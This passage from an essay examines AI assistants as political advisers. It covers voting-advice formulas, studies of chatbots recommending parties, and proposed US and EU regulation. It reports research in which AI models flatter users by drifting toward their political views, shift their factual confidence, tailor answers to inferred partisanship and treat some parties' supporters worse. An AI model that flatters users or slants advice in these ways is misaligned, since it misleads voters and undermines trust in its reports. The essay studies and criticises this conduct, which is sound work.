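| Total | | | 2 | | 3 |

The largest possible total distance is 8, so party A matches the user by 1 − 2/8 = 75% and party B by 1 − 3/8 = 62.5%. If the user cares especially about the second statement and doubles its weight, A's total distance rises to 4, B's stays at 3, and the largest possible total becomes 10. A's match then falls to 60% and B's rises to 70%.

The choice of statements matters just as much. If the designers had left out the third, B would have won without any weighting, by 83% to 67%. Choosing and weighting statements are therefore political decisions, even though the arithmetic is the same for everyone.

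Germany's Wahl-O-Mat uses an equivalent method. The public agency that runs the site, bpb, explains in *Rechenmodell* (2022) that a party gets two points for giving the same answer as the user, one for an answer one step away and none for the opposite answer. Users can double a statement's weight or skip it. A party that answered "neutral" to every statement would therefore score at least 50% with every user.

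The Wahl-O-Mat's organisers also have a procedure for choosing the statements. *In use millions of times*, a page by the site's design agency, 3pc, explains that 20 to 25 young and first-time voters draft 80 to 100 statements with help from experts. The parties respond, and political scientists check their answers. A second workshop then picks 38 statements that cover a wide range of important topics and divide the parties. Outsiders can see who chose the statements and complain about a missing topic, though the choice is still political.

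The formula itself meets the mirror-image standard exactly, because reversing every answer the user and the parties gave leaves all the percentages unchanged. An assistant that makes its own choice of issues and weights for each user is not guaranteed to meet the standard.

### When a model does the matching

Some new tools combine the two approaches. Retrieval Augmented Voting, a website for California's June 2026 primary for governor, uses OpenAI's models to analyse the candidates' positions. According to PulseAugur's *AI tool helps voters navigate California governor primary*, it ranks candidates by how much the user cares about each issue and by cosine similarity. Software of this kind typically represents each text's meaning as a long list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Nobody can check those numbers by reading them, and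 two paragraphs about rent control may score as similar even if one supports it and the other opposes it. The site doesn't help with tactical voting.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested whether a general-purpose model could do the matching alone. They used a survey in which 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 election gave their views on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, and rated how much each issue mattered to them. The researchers gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash, which named a party for each voter. They then measured the voters' weighted distance from each party, using party positions assigned by experts.

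Just over half of the voters would have been closer to the party Gemini named than to the one they had voted for. About a third had already voted for the party Gemini named, and roughly 12% would have been further from it than from their own choice. The estimated improvement was 43% larger for voters least interested in politics than for those most interested, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

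That supports the argument about equal access, since the usual users of voting advice applications are young, highly educated and already interested in politics. But none of these voters saw Gemini's advice, and three issues leave out many good reasons to choose a party. The study shows how much the advice could help people, but we don't yet know whether they would ask for it and follow it.

Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election cycle, which tested an AI voter guide built on Ballotpedia data. Those who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. The ratings are encouraging, but people can trust a guide that leads them to the wrong candidate. The researchers also point out that people with limited political knowledge are the least likely to use voter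 guides.

Some voters may consult chatbots because they already have one open for other reasons. *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports a September survey in which Democrats and Republicans said they consulted chatbots about elections at similar rates.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes getting this help from Claude before the California primary. He told Claude that he was a centrist liberal who wanted more housing and was wary of government overreach, named three political writers he liked, and asked for advice on each race. For state superintendent of schools, Claude recommended Al Muratsuchi, who had co-written a law funding phonics-based reading lessons, a cause that one of the writers had championed. On a local college tax, Claude leaned weakly towards voting yes, although it reported that a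 flooring company with contracts from the college district had given about half of the campaign's money.

Alexander graded Claude on ten difficult races. Claude chose the candidate he eventually voted for in five and his second choice in three. In the other two, he disagreed but could see its reasons. The score is generous, because Claude's advice helped him decide how to vote. But he still made his own decisions, and chose somebody else after reading the case for Muratsuchi.

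### Flattery

An assistant that flatters users on both sides of an issue treats them equally but gives them bad help. For example, it might tell a supporter of rent control that the policy always works and an opponent that it never does.

An assistant that serves partisan users may drift towards their views. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested this by having AI models pose as users with different politics and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, without stating their ideology. The assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts.

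A simple model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) shows how flattery keeps people apart. Two users start with different estimates, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, of some fact. The assistant has evidence about it, but shifts its report by $\beta$ in each user's preferred direction. The users expect a shift of $\hat{\beta}$ and subtract it. If they give the assistant's report a weight of $w$ and their own estimate a weight of $1-w$, the difference between them after the advice is

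$$(1-w)(\mu_1-\mu_2) + 2w(\beta-\hat{\beta}).$$

Suppose one user thinks a policy will create 30,000 jobs, another thinks it will destroy 10,000, and each averages their own estimate with the assistant's. An honest assistant gives both the same estimate, which narrows the gap between them from 40,000 jobs to 20,000. If it secretly raises its estimate by 10,000 for the first user and lowers it by 10,000 for the second, the gap narrows only to 30,000. If it shifts each estimate by 20,000, the users end up as far apart as they started, although both consulted the same well-informed source.

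In this model, users who correctly anticipate the amount of flattery can discount it and lose nothing on average. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion. Its AI knows more than the user about some fact that affects which choice is best for her. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off she believes she is, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what she would like to be true.

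In Egorov and Sonin's model, a sophisticated user knows about the AI's tilt and filters out the predictable part. She still learns less than she could have, because the tilt also makes the AI's messages depend less on the facts. If an adviser says something pleasant whether the news is good or bad, she can't infer the news from the advice. A naive user mistakes the pleasant message for information, so her political preferences start to distort her factual beliefs. Egorov and Sonin show that this can produce polarization and radicalization. As users become more sophisticated, they interpret the advice better, but the advice itself can get worse.

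They also find that the distortion matters most when a person's beliefs conflict with their preferences, the opposite of what we might expect from an echo chamber. Suppose a tenant wants rent control but suspects that it would reduce the number of flats. An AI could please her by playing down that suspicion, whereas a tenant who already thinks rent control works needs less reassurance. The people at greatest risk may therefore be those who have doubts about their own side.

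Another of their results is that better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice, which counts against the argument about equal access. Atkinson and Saproza didn't find this pattern in Gemini, whose recommendations fell about equally far short of the best available party for educated and uneducated voters. But their test could easily have missed it, because they gave Gemini only a row of numbers for each voter, with no conversation in which it could try to please anyone.

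The mirror-image standard therefore needs the condition that the user's aim may change the recommendation but must not change the facts. A supporter and an opponent of rent control should hear the same estimate of its effect on housing. Egorov and Sonin's model also suggests a test: independently vary what a user wants and what she believes, which gives four users for a question like this one, and check whether all four get the same estimate. Testers can do this even when nobody knows the right estimate.

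Users may accept the result more readily than companies fear. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people facing a dilemma chose to consult an AI adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision in 40% of cases, and one that shared both in 31%. Many people evidently want an adviser that starts from their values but might still disagree with them.

### Guessing the user's politics

An assistant can also tailor its help to a user's politics without being asked. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models 573 questions, each in 22 versions, almost every day from July to November 2024. Some versions began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The researchers collected 16 million responses, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related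 AI responses*.

All the models the researchers analysed for this effect changed their answers somewhat. Gemini 1.0 Pro changed the most and GPT-4 generally the least, while GPT-4o reacted mainly to party labels. Asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a self-described Democrat an answer that began with access and affordability. It gave a Republican a list of Republican priorities, including health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. Much of the content was the same, but the order and emphasis differed.

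The study measured how much the answers differed, which doesn't show that any were worse. Its models are also old now, but newer assistants can learn about a user without any such statement. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's reasoning and vocabulary varied with the political views it inferred from its memory and custom instructions, even when the answers covered the same topics. In Timoneda's experiment, users who had talked only about abortion then asked about gun control, and Grok's answers moved towards the position that the users' comments on abortion would suggest.

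Hall, who wants users to declare their politics, built a prototype that gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of perspectives. He also sketches a version that shows two perspectives side by side, and one in which people choose a perspective before they start. He admits that people may ignore the menu, find two answers tiresome, or resent having to choose a perspective before a conversation that turns out not to be political. Sarah Cen told Kulp that it might be better to start with a fairly generic answer and add detail as the conversation goes on.

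Cen's advice seems right for a question about the healthcare debate, because the user's party has no bearing on what the debate is about. But when a user asks "which of these candidates suits me?", her politics are part of the question, and a generic answer only delays the useful one. The assistant should still stick to what she has said. Alexander thinks Claude guessed from the word "liberal" that he leaned Democratic, and then steered him away from Republicans more than he wanted. Claude could have asked whether he would consider Republicans. Next time, he plans to tell it to cross party lines when there is a good enough reason.

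It may be impossible to stop a model from inferring a user's politics. All six assistants in Timoneda's study could place users roughly correctly on an ideological scale after a few messages. But companies can test whether the inference affects an assistant's recommendations by giving it the same stated aims with different hints about the user's identity and comparing the results.

### Unequal help

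Most leading models score above 90% on Anthropic's paired prompts, but those prompts mostly ask for essays and analysis, and models can be less even-handed when they give advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) first had each of six models pick a side on a question. It then asked each model to argue for a given side and, separately, to advise a user who faced the decision and leaned one way. All six moved towards their own opinions when giving advice, by very different amounts. On public policy, some mostly followed the user, some pushed their own view and some abstained. A model could therefore write equally good essays for two partisans but, when advising them, try to talk one out of her plan.

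Advice can also be worse for one side because the model has less information about its parties. Atkinson and Saproza compared Gemini's party recommendations with those of a formula like the Wahl-O-Mat's, applied to the experts' party positions. The recommendations were the same for just under 70% of voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% for the formula, and the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. Following Gemini instead of the formula left people who had voted for the AfD almost no worse off, while supporters of Die Linke and the BSW, another small party, lost the most.

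In Japan, by contrast, models recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters far too often. The errors don't consistently favor one end of politics, but a Die Linke supporter still gets worse advice than an AfD supporter. The German result would be surprising if Gemini had an established left-wing bias. It makes more sense if models have better information about some parties than others. Atkinson and Saproza suggest this as one explanation, since the AfD gets a great deal of news coverage, but they can't confirm it.

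So better sources should help. *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (2024) found that the larger models of the time matched over 80% of positions in the European Parliament elections, though accuracy varied widely between political groups. Accuracy rose above 90% when the researchers supplied information selected by experts, but automatic web searches improved the larger model they tested by only about 3%.

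Relying on sources won't make an assistant's answers about every candidate equally good, because some candidates publish very little. *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), from Higher Ground Labs, an investor in Democratic campaign technology, notes that chatbots constantly cited the state's page of candidate statements. Only one of the four candidates for governor whom the debrief's speakers had tracked had submitted a statement. An assistant should look further for information on the other three, for instance in their voting records, and tell the user if it still finds little. If it has made the same effort for everyone, any remaining difference in the quality of its answers is mostly the candidates' own doing.

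### Sides that aren't symmetrical

In a country with many parties, a user may have no obvious opposite. The opposite of a Green voter could be a conservative who wants less climate policy or a liberal who wants lower taxes. The best way to extend the standard is to require equal help for supporters of any two parties. The seven parties in the German study would make 21 pairs to test.

A separate problem is that an assistant that helps everyone equally well will give more total help to the larger side. The same is true of a library, and few people think librarians should be less helpful to members of the larger party. A standard of equal help protects a small party's supporters from worse service, but it doesn't make up for their small number.

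A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings could make it partisan without ever deciding to. If most of the people who rate the answers share the same politics, the assistant may learn to please them at the expense of everyone else. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) explores this with a simulation in which people choose the model that suits their politics and their feedback then changes that model. To keep its assistant neutral, the company would have to give each side's ratings equal total weight or stop using ratings to train political answers.

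The sides can also differ in honesty. Suppose one campaign relies on a false claim that its opponent voted to cut pensions. If a supporter asks for a leaflet repeating the claim, the assistant should write the leaflet without it and explain why. If that campaign makes more false claims than its opponent, the assistant will turn its supporters down more often. This is consistent with the standard as long as the assistant would reject an equally false claim from the other side. To check this, testers have to compare equally false claims from both sides, which takes more work than swapping party names.

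The standard also doesn't determine which aims are legitimate. An assistant that would help either party send its opponents' voters to the wrong polling place treats the parties equally, but it shouldn't help anyone do that. The company has to set such limits separately and apply them to everyone.

### From matching views to sending money

Political requests need more safeguards as they get closer to action, particularly once money is involved.

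| Request | What the user states | What the assistant shows | Sources | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match my views | Issues and how much each matters | Agreement on each issue, and near ties | Official positions, voting records | Before using anything from memory |
| Help me vote tactically | Whom to help or stop | The forecast, and what would change the advice | Recent polls, election rules | That it has understood the aim |
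| Choose one party's candidate for my donation | The goal within the party, and the budget | Why money would help this candidate more | Polls, financial reports, the company's own political ties | That the user wants to give, before any payment |
| Send the money | Recipient, amount and date | Fees, legal limits and what becomes public | The campaign's official payment page | Approval of the exact payment |

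When an assistant matches a voter with candidates, it should show how it got the result, as a voting advice application does. A voter who sees that one issue decided the match can reconsider how much she cares about it. Alexander found that Claude had treated him almost as a single-issue voter because he put housing first in his description. It had also ignored fringe candidates because he hadn't mentioned that he likes to support them in unimportant races. He could correct both mistakes because he could see Claude's reasons.

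For tactical voting, the assistant should state its forecast, because a few points in the polls can change the advice. In an invented example, Bass polls at 34%, Pratt at 26% and Raman at 25%. Taylor's best vote is for Raman, who could take Pratt's place in the runoff. If Bass and Raman swap figures, Taylor's best vote is for Bass. If Pratt has 40% and the others have 25% each, Bass or Raman will almost certainly face Pratt in the runoff, and Taylor should vote for whichever of them is more likely to beat him.

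In that last case, a Pratt supporter might want to vote for whichever opponent Pratt could beat more easily. People may find this more distasteful than Taylor's plan, but both are tactical voting. An assistant that helps Taylor work out her best vote but lectures the Pratt supporter about sincerity fails the mirror-image test.

To test an assistant's neutrality on donations within a party, testers would have to swap the candidates instead of the parties. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers one such contest, the Manhattan primary between Alex Bores and Micah Lasher, whose donors were probably nearly all Democrats. The assistant also has to ask what the donor wants for her party, such as a more electable nominee or a more left-wing platform.

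Before an agent sends a donation, it should show the user the committee's full name, the amount, the payment date and whether the gift will repeat, then wait for approval. A request like "Give something to the Democrats in close races" is enough to start the research but not to authorise five payments. Approval for one donation shouldn't count as approval for the next, since the donor's budget or the state of the race may have changed.

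The mirror-image standard also applies to payment. In March, ChatGPT warned users about fundraising links only when they led to the Republican fundraising platform. If an agent treated payments the same way, Republican donors would get worse help even if its research for them had been just as good. Testers should therefore follow matched donations through to the payment page.

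## Should governments require assistants to be neutral?

A company that promises to help users of every party equally can quietly drop that promise a month before an election, while a law would be harder to drop. So far, the US government has acted mainly as a buyer of AI and as a consumer-protection regulator, and the European Union regulates assistants according to the uses their makers intend. None of these measures requires assistants to help Republicans and Democrats equally well.

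### The government as customer

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed that July, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

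The word "intentionally" makes the second principle mostly a rule about what developers intend. A model that leans left because of the Reddit posts in its training data would comply, and so would one that gave Mia Taylor the progressive advice she requested. Read literally, the principle would even allow a company to sell the government an openly progressive model if it published the instructions that made it progressive.

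The order's examples of bias all come from one side of politics. They include an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers, and a model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements while celebrating those of other groups. Those were real failures, but the order also lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts that distort AI, and Americans disagree about how much either explains. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

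The director of the White House budget office issued the detailed guidance that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report biased answers, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. They may ask for more, particularly if the public will use the assistant. This can include system prompts, changes the company made to comply with state or foreign rules, and the results of bias tests such as political prompt pairs.

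The prompt pairs are optional, so an agency can buy an assistant without seeing any evidence of how it treats the two parties. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) was applying the guidance by May. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

If a vendor won't correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. That is a heavy penalty under a standard that doesn't clearly define what counts as neutral, and it gives vendors a reason to find out what the current administration likes.

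The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but companies usually sell agencies the same underlying model that the public uses. Companies can write a separate system prompt for government customers at almost no cost, but training a separate model is expensive. A company that changes its training to win federal contracts will therefore probably change everyone's assistant.

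### Hidden ideology as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) goes further, because it has power over what companies sell to the public. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, after another executive order required it to address the subject, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which secretly steering an assistant towards an ideological goal could count as deception.

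The argument is that companies advertise their assistants as useful and accurate, and people who ask a question generally want a true answer even if they don't say so. TechFreedom (2026) quotes the draft as saying that "truth and accuracy are in many cases implicit objectives". A company that secretly steers the answer towards some other goal has therefore misled users about the product. Under the legal test, as the law firm Reed Smith describes it in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and to affect that person's decision about the product.

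Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the proposal concerns intentional steering, so it does not cover honest mistakes. A user can also ask for something other than accuracy, such as entertainment. A company can protect itself by clearly disclosing that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect" (FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026).

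This theory would fill a gap in campaign-finance law. A company that trained its model to describe Candidate Smith's record a little more warmly than her opponent's would probably have nothing to report under that law, but under the FTC's approach it would have deceived every user who asked for a fair comparison. Refusals are harder to classify. If a user asks whom to vote for and gets two balanced paragraphs, the company has steered her away from her request to serve its own objective. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their policies on this, which may be enough disclosure, though hardly any voters will have read them.

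The draft also targets state laws. The FTC argues that a company may deceive consumers by altering its model's answers, even to comply with a law like Colorado's AI Act, and that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that on this view even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses might break the law.

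The FTC received more than 300 comments before the 31 July deadline, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, wanted the FTC to adopt the statement in full. It argued that no reasonable consumer would expect a product sold as reliable to take overwhelmingly liberal positions. Analysts at the free-market R Street Institute doubted that the FTC could prove deception when most models already carry disclaimers. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the big companies promise and concluded that the FTC might have no viable case.

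The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final statement as of early December. Even a final statement would only give the agency's reading of existing law, and the FTC would still have to persuade a court that a particular company had deceived people.

### Letters from politicians

Officials can put pressure on companies without any new rule. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta under the state's consumer-protection law. Somebody had asked their chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Trump last, according to Bailey's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. The release does not list Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that ranked Trump last, but Microsoft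 still received Bailey's letter (2025).

Bailey called the ranking contrary to "objective historical facts" and cited the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem. The move is evidence for one side of the argument, but ranking presidents also requires deciding how much weight to give an embassy move compared with a speech or an appointment. A balanced answer would therefore have been better than any ranking, including one that put Trump first. Kazaryan and Haek point out that Missouri had earlier sued the Biden administration for pressuring social media companies in much the same way.

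No state seems to have passed a law specifically about how chatbots answer political questions. In May 2026, Representatives Michael Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to seven AI companies about the midterms. In their letter (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026), they compared the companies' responsibilities to those of a broadcaster or publisher. They asked whether anybody had audited the models' answers about federal candidates, whether the companies would publish the results before November, and how quickly the companies would correct an error that a candidate reported.

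Those are sensible questions, but the last one on Lawler and Gottheimer's list is less so. They wanted a written promise not to give less weight to official campaign and congressional websites. Every serious candidate has a campaign site, but only sitting members of Congress have a congressional one. An assistant that kept the promise would have an extra favorable source for each incumbent, and it would be less able to check a candidate's claims against the voting record. I don't think they planned this advantage, but such things tend to happen when candidates help write the rules for describing candidates.

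### The First Amendment

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the main obstacle to a direct requirement of neutrality in the United States. Florida and Texas had limited large social media platforms' ability to remove or demote posts, because legislators believed the platforms were silencing conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that selecting and arranging posts in a feed is editorial judgement, like a newspaper's, and that a state can't override that judgement to get a better balance of views. She wrote that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" what it thinks biased. A law that required ChatGPT to treat both parties equally would be trying to do that.

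*Moody* concerned feeds of other people's posts, whereas an assistant writes its own text. That difference could strengthen the protection, since writing is more obviously speech than sorting is, or weaken it, because no human chose the words. Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a company that leaves moderation to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

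The companies' best argument is that people chose the political rules, since OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are written decisions about what a model should express. Nobody chose a lean that came from the training text, so it is harder to call that editorial judgement. The First Amendment may therefore protect a company's deliberate slant better than an accidental one, yet the executive order and the FTC's draft deal almost entirely with deliberate slant.

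Supporters of the federal measures have two replies. The first is that a government may choose what it buys. If a department wants a neutral drafting tool, it can specify one without restricting anyone's speech. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, the government can demand neutral answers from the assistant it pays for but should not be able to make a contract depend on what the company's public chatbot says about the president. The executive order comes close to doing that, because it covers how a model is "developed" and most companies develop one model for all their customers.

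The other reply is that the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. If a company advertised an objective assistant and secretly trained it to favor Smith, the FTC could punish it for lying without deciding which candidate deserved praise. But that requires a claim definite enough to be false, such as "We do not train our model to favor any party", rather than a vague one like "helpful". The draft relies heavily on promises that the FTC thinks companies make implicitly, and the more the FTC reads into those promises, the more it has to judge the answers themselves. Scholars at the Cato Institute fear in their *Public Comment* that the FTC would become an "arbiter of truth".

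The FTC has overreached before. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes the agency's 1978 plan to limit advertisements for sugary foods during children's television, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and classes as high-risk any system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or the way people vote. Tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics, are exempt. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, examine the training data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and register the system in a public database. The Act doesn't require equal treatment of parties, although a provider that examined its data properly might discover that its system was treating them unequally.

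Whether this covers ChatGPT or Claude depends on the word "intended". The Act defines a system's purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general assistant that answers a question about voting is probably outside the category, since its maker offers it for everything from recipes to software. A chatbot sold as a voting adviser is harder to classify. A tool that tells people which party suits them is meant to affect their choice, though its maker would reply that it only informs voters. If a small firm builds such a tool on a large company's model, the small firm becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

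The careful builder of a voting tool may face more regulation than a company whose general assistant gives the same advice to far more people. The provider of a general assistant can also stay outside the regulated category by telling users in its terms not to use the product to decide how to vote. The chatbots that the Dutch data protection authority tested were general assistants.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses like this one, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported in the spring that negotiators had reached a political agreement on the package. The duties for the election category will therefore probably apply from December 2027, but a company planning a voting tool should check the final text.

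A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label naming the sponsor and the election concerned, with information about the money paid and any targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only with their explicit consent, and may not use sensitive data, such as political opinions, to profile them. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising in the three months before a vote.

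These rules would apply if a party paid for a favorable mention in an assistant's answers, and the ban on profiling by political opinion would cause problems for an assistant that remembers its users' politics. Unpaid advice that a voter requests probably isn't advertising. But the definition covers a company's in-house messages if they are designed to influence a vote, so it might apply to a company that deliberately trained its assistant to promote Smith. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU. Some voters may be glad, but small parties lost a cheap way to reach people. They would lose another if AI companies responded to a neutrality law by refusing all political questions.

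### Who would decide what is neutral?

Supporters of regulation start from the number of users. Lawler and Gottheimer argue that a small bias, repeated to tens of millions of people, could shape opinion in ways no newspaper could. Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* raises concerns about "hidden design choices" and gives the example of Gemini, which named several Republicans and no Democrats when asked which of the 100 senators had broken its hate speech policies. The people who make those choices are unelected, and some give millions to candidates and super PACs, so they have their own interest in who wins.

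I find this a persuasive case for watching the companies, but it doesn't follow that a government should write the answers. Governments have an even larger stake in elections than AI companies do. The FTC's chairman said he wanted a final policy that would advance one of President Trump's goals. CyberScoop found that the draft's footnotes mention Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration, more than half a dozen times, often as an example of bias. The draft mentions Grok once, in a footnote that quotes an advertisement for its truth-seeking, and doesn't mention that Elon Musk has intervened when Grok's answers annoyed him.

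We can apply a paired test to the FTC itself by asking whether it would pursue a company that secretly steered its model to the right as readily as one that steered to the left. Musk's changes to Grok fit the FTC's theory almost perfectly, but the FTC left them out. A Democratic administration might make the opposite omission, which would be no better. Many commenters, including conservatives, warned that future governments would inherit the power. This concern is plausible because a federal judge has already found that the government's early reviews of ABC's broadcasting licences were retaliation for speech.

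A regulator's bias can also spread further than a company's. Users can check OpenAI's assistant for bias by comparing it with Gemini, but if a regulator defines neutrality badly, every assistant has to lean the same way and comparing them won't reveal the error. Supporters of regulation can fairly answer that few people compare assistants, and that three or four companies with the same habits don't give users much choice. So it makes sense for the law to help outsiders compare assistants.

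### Making the companies show their work

Free Press, in *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort*, contrasts the proposal with giving independent researchers access to the companies' systems. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) also offer disclosure and transparency as alternatives. Transparency can take several forms, and each would reveal different faults.

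| Measure | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the instructions | A deliberate rule, such as one to praise a party | A lean from training text, ratings or web pages |
| Publishing the company's own tests | Unequal help on the questions it chose | Unequal help on the questions it left out |
| Outside audits | Unequal help on questions the company can't prepare for | How real users phrase things, and who gives up |
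| Researcher access to conversations | Which users get refused or flattered in practice | Conversations that users keep private |

Publishing the instructions that companies give their models is the least expensive option, and OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of this. Published instructions would not have revealed that the Japanese models kept recommending the Communist Party, because nobody had instructed them to. Tests catch this kind of problem, but a company can train its model to pass a published test such as Anthropic's paired prompts.

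An auditor can avoid this by keeping the questions secret until afterwards, and the number needed isn't large. Suppose an assistant refuses one side's voters with a probability around $p$, and the auditor wants to detect a gap of $d$ between the two sides. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the gap, each side needs about

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

requests. For a gap like GPT-5 Mini's in the Japanese test, with $p = 0.19$ and $d = 0.047$, the formula gives roughly 1,100 requests per side, which a program can send in an afternoon. A gap of one percentage point would take more than twenty times as many. (The formula assumes independent requests, so sending one prompt a thousand times doesn't count.)

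Auditors must be allowed to test the product that voters use. If they had tested only the programming interface, they would have missed ChatGPT's refusals before the 2024 European election. But companies' terms often forbid automated use of the ordinary app. A law protecting good-faith researchers from bans and lawsuits would place little burden on the companies, without regulating what their assistants say.

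Access to real conversations is more valuable and more dangerous, because people tell assistants their politics. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. An assistant is covered only if the European Commission designates it, or the part of it that searches the web, as one of these services. Researchers studying political advice might need only counts of refusals by topic, so they wouldn't have to read anyone's messages.

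Compulsory disclosure can also fail in American courts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law that made AI companies report on "ideological bias" would face the same challenge. A law that required raw results, such as how often a model refused each half of a set of matched prompts, would be more likely to survive, because the company wouldn't have to adopt the government's view of what bias is.

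If a government agency chose the prompts for an audit, it could slant the results by picking topics on which one party's voters fare badly. Each party, small ones included, could instead submit its own matched requests, and the auditor could run them all and publish every answer. The government's role would then be to punish companies that lied about their results. If a company advertised a 95% score for even-handedness but had scored 70%, the FTC could bring a case under existing law without having to decide what counts as ideological bias.
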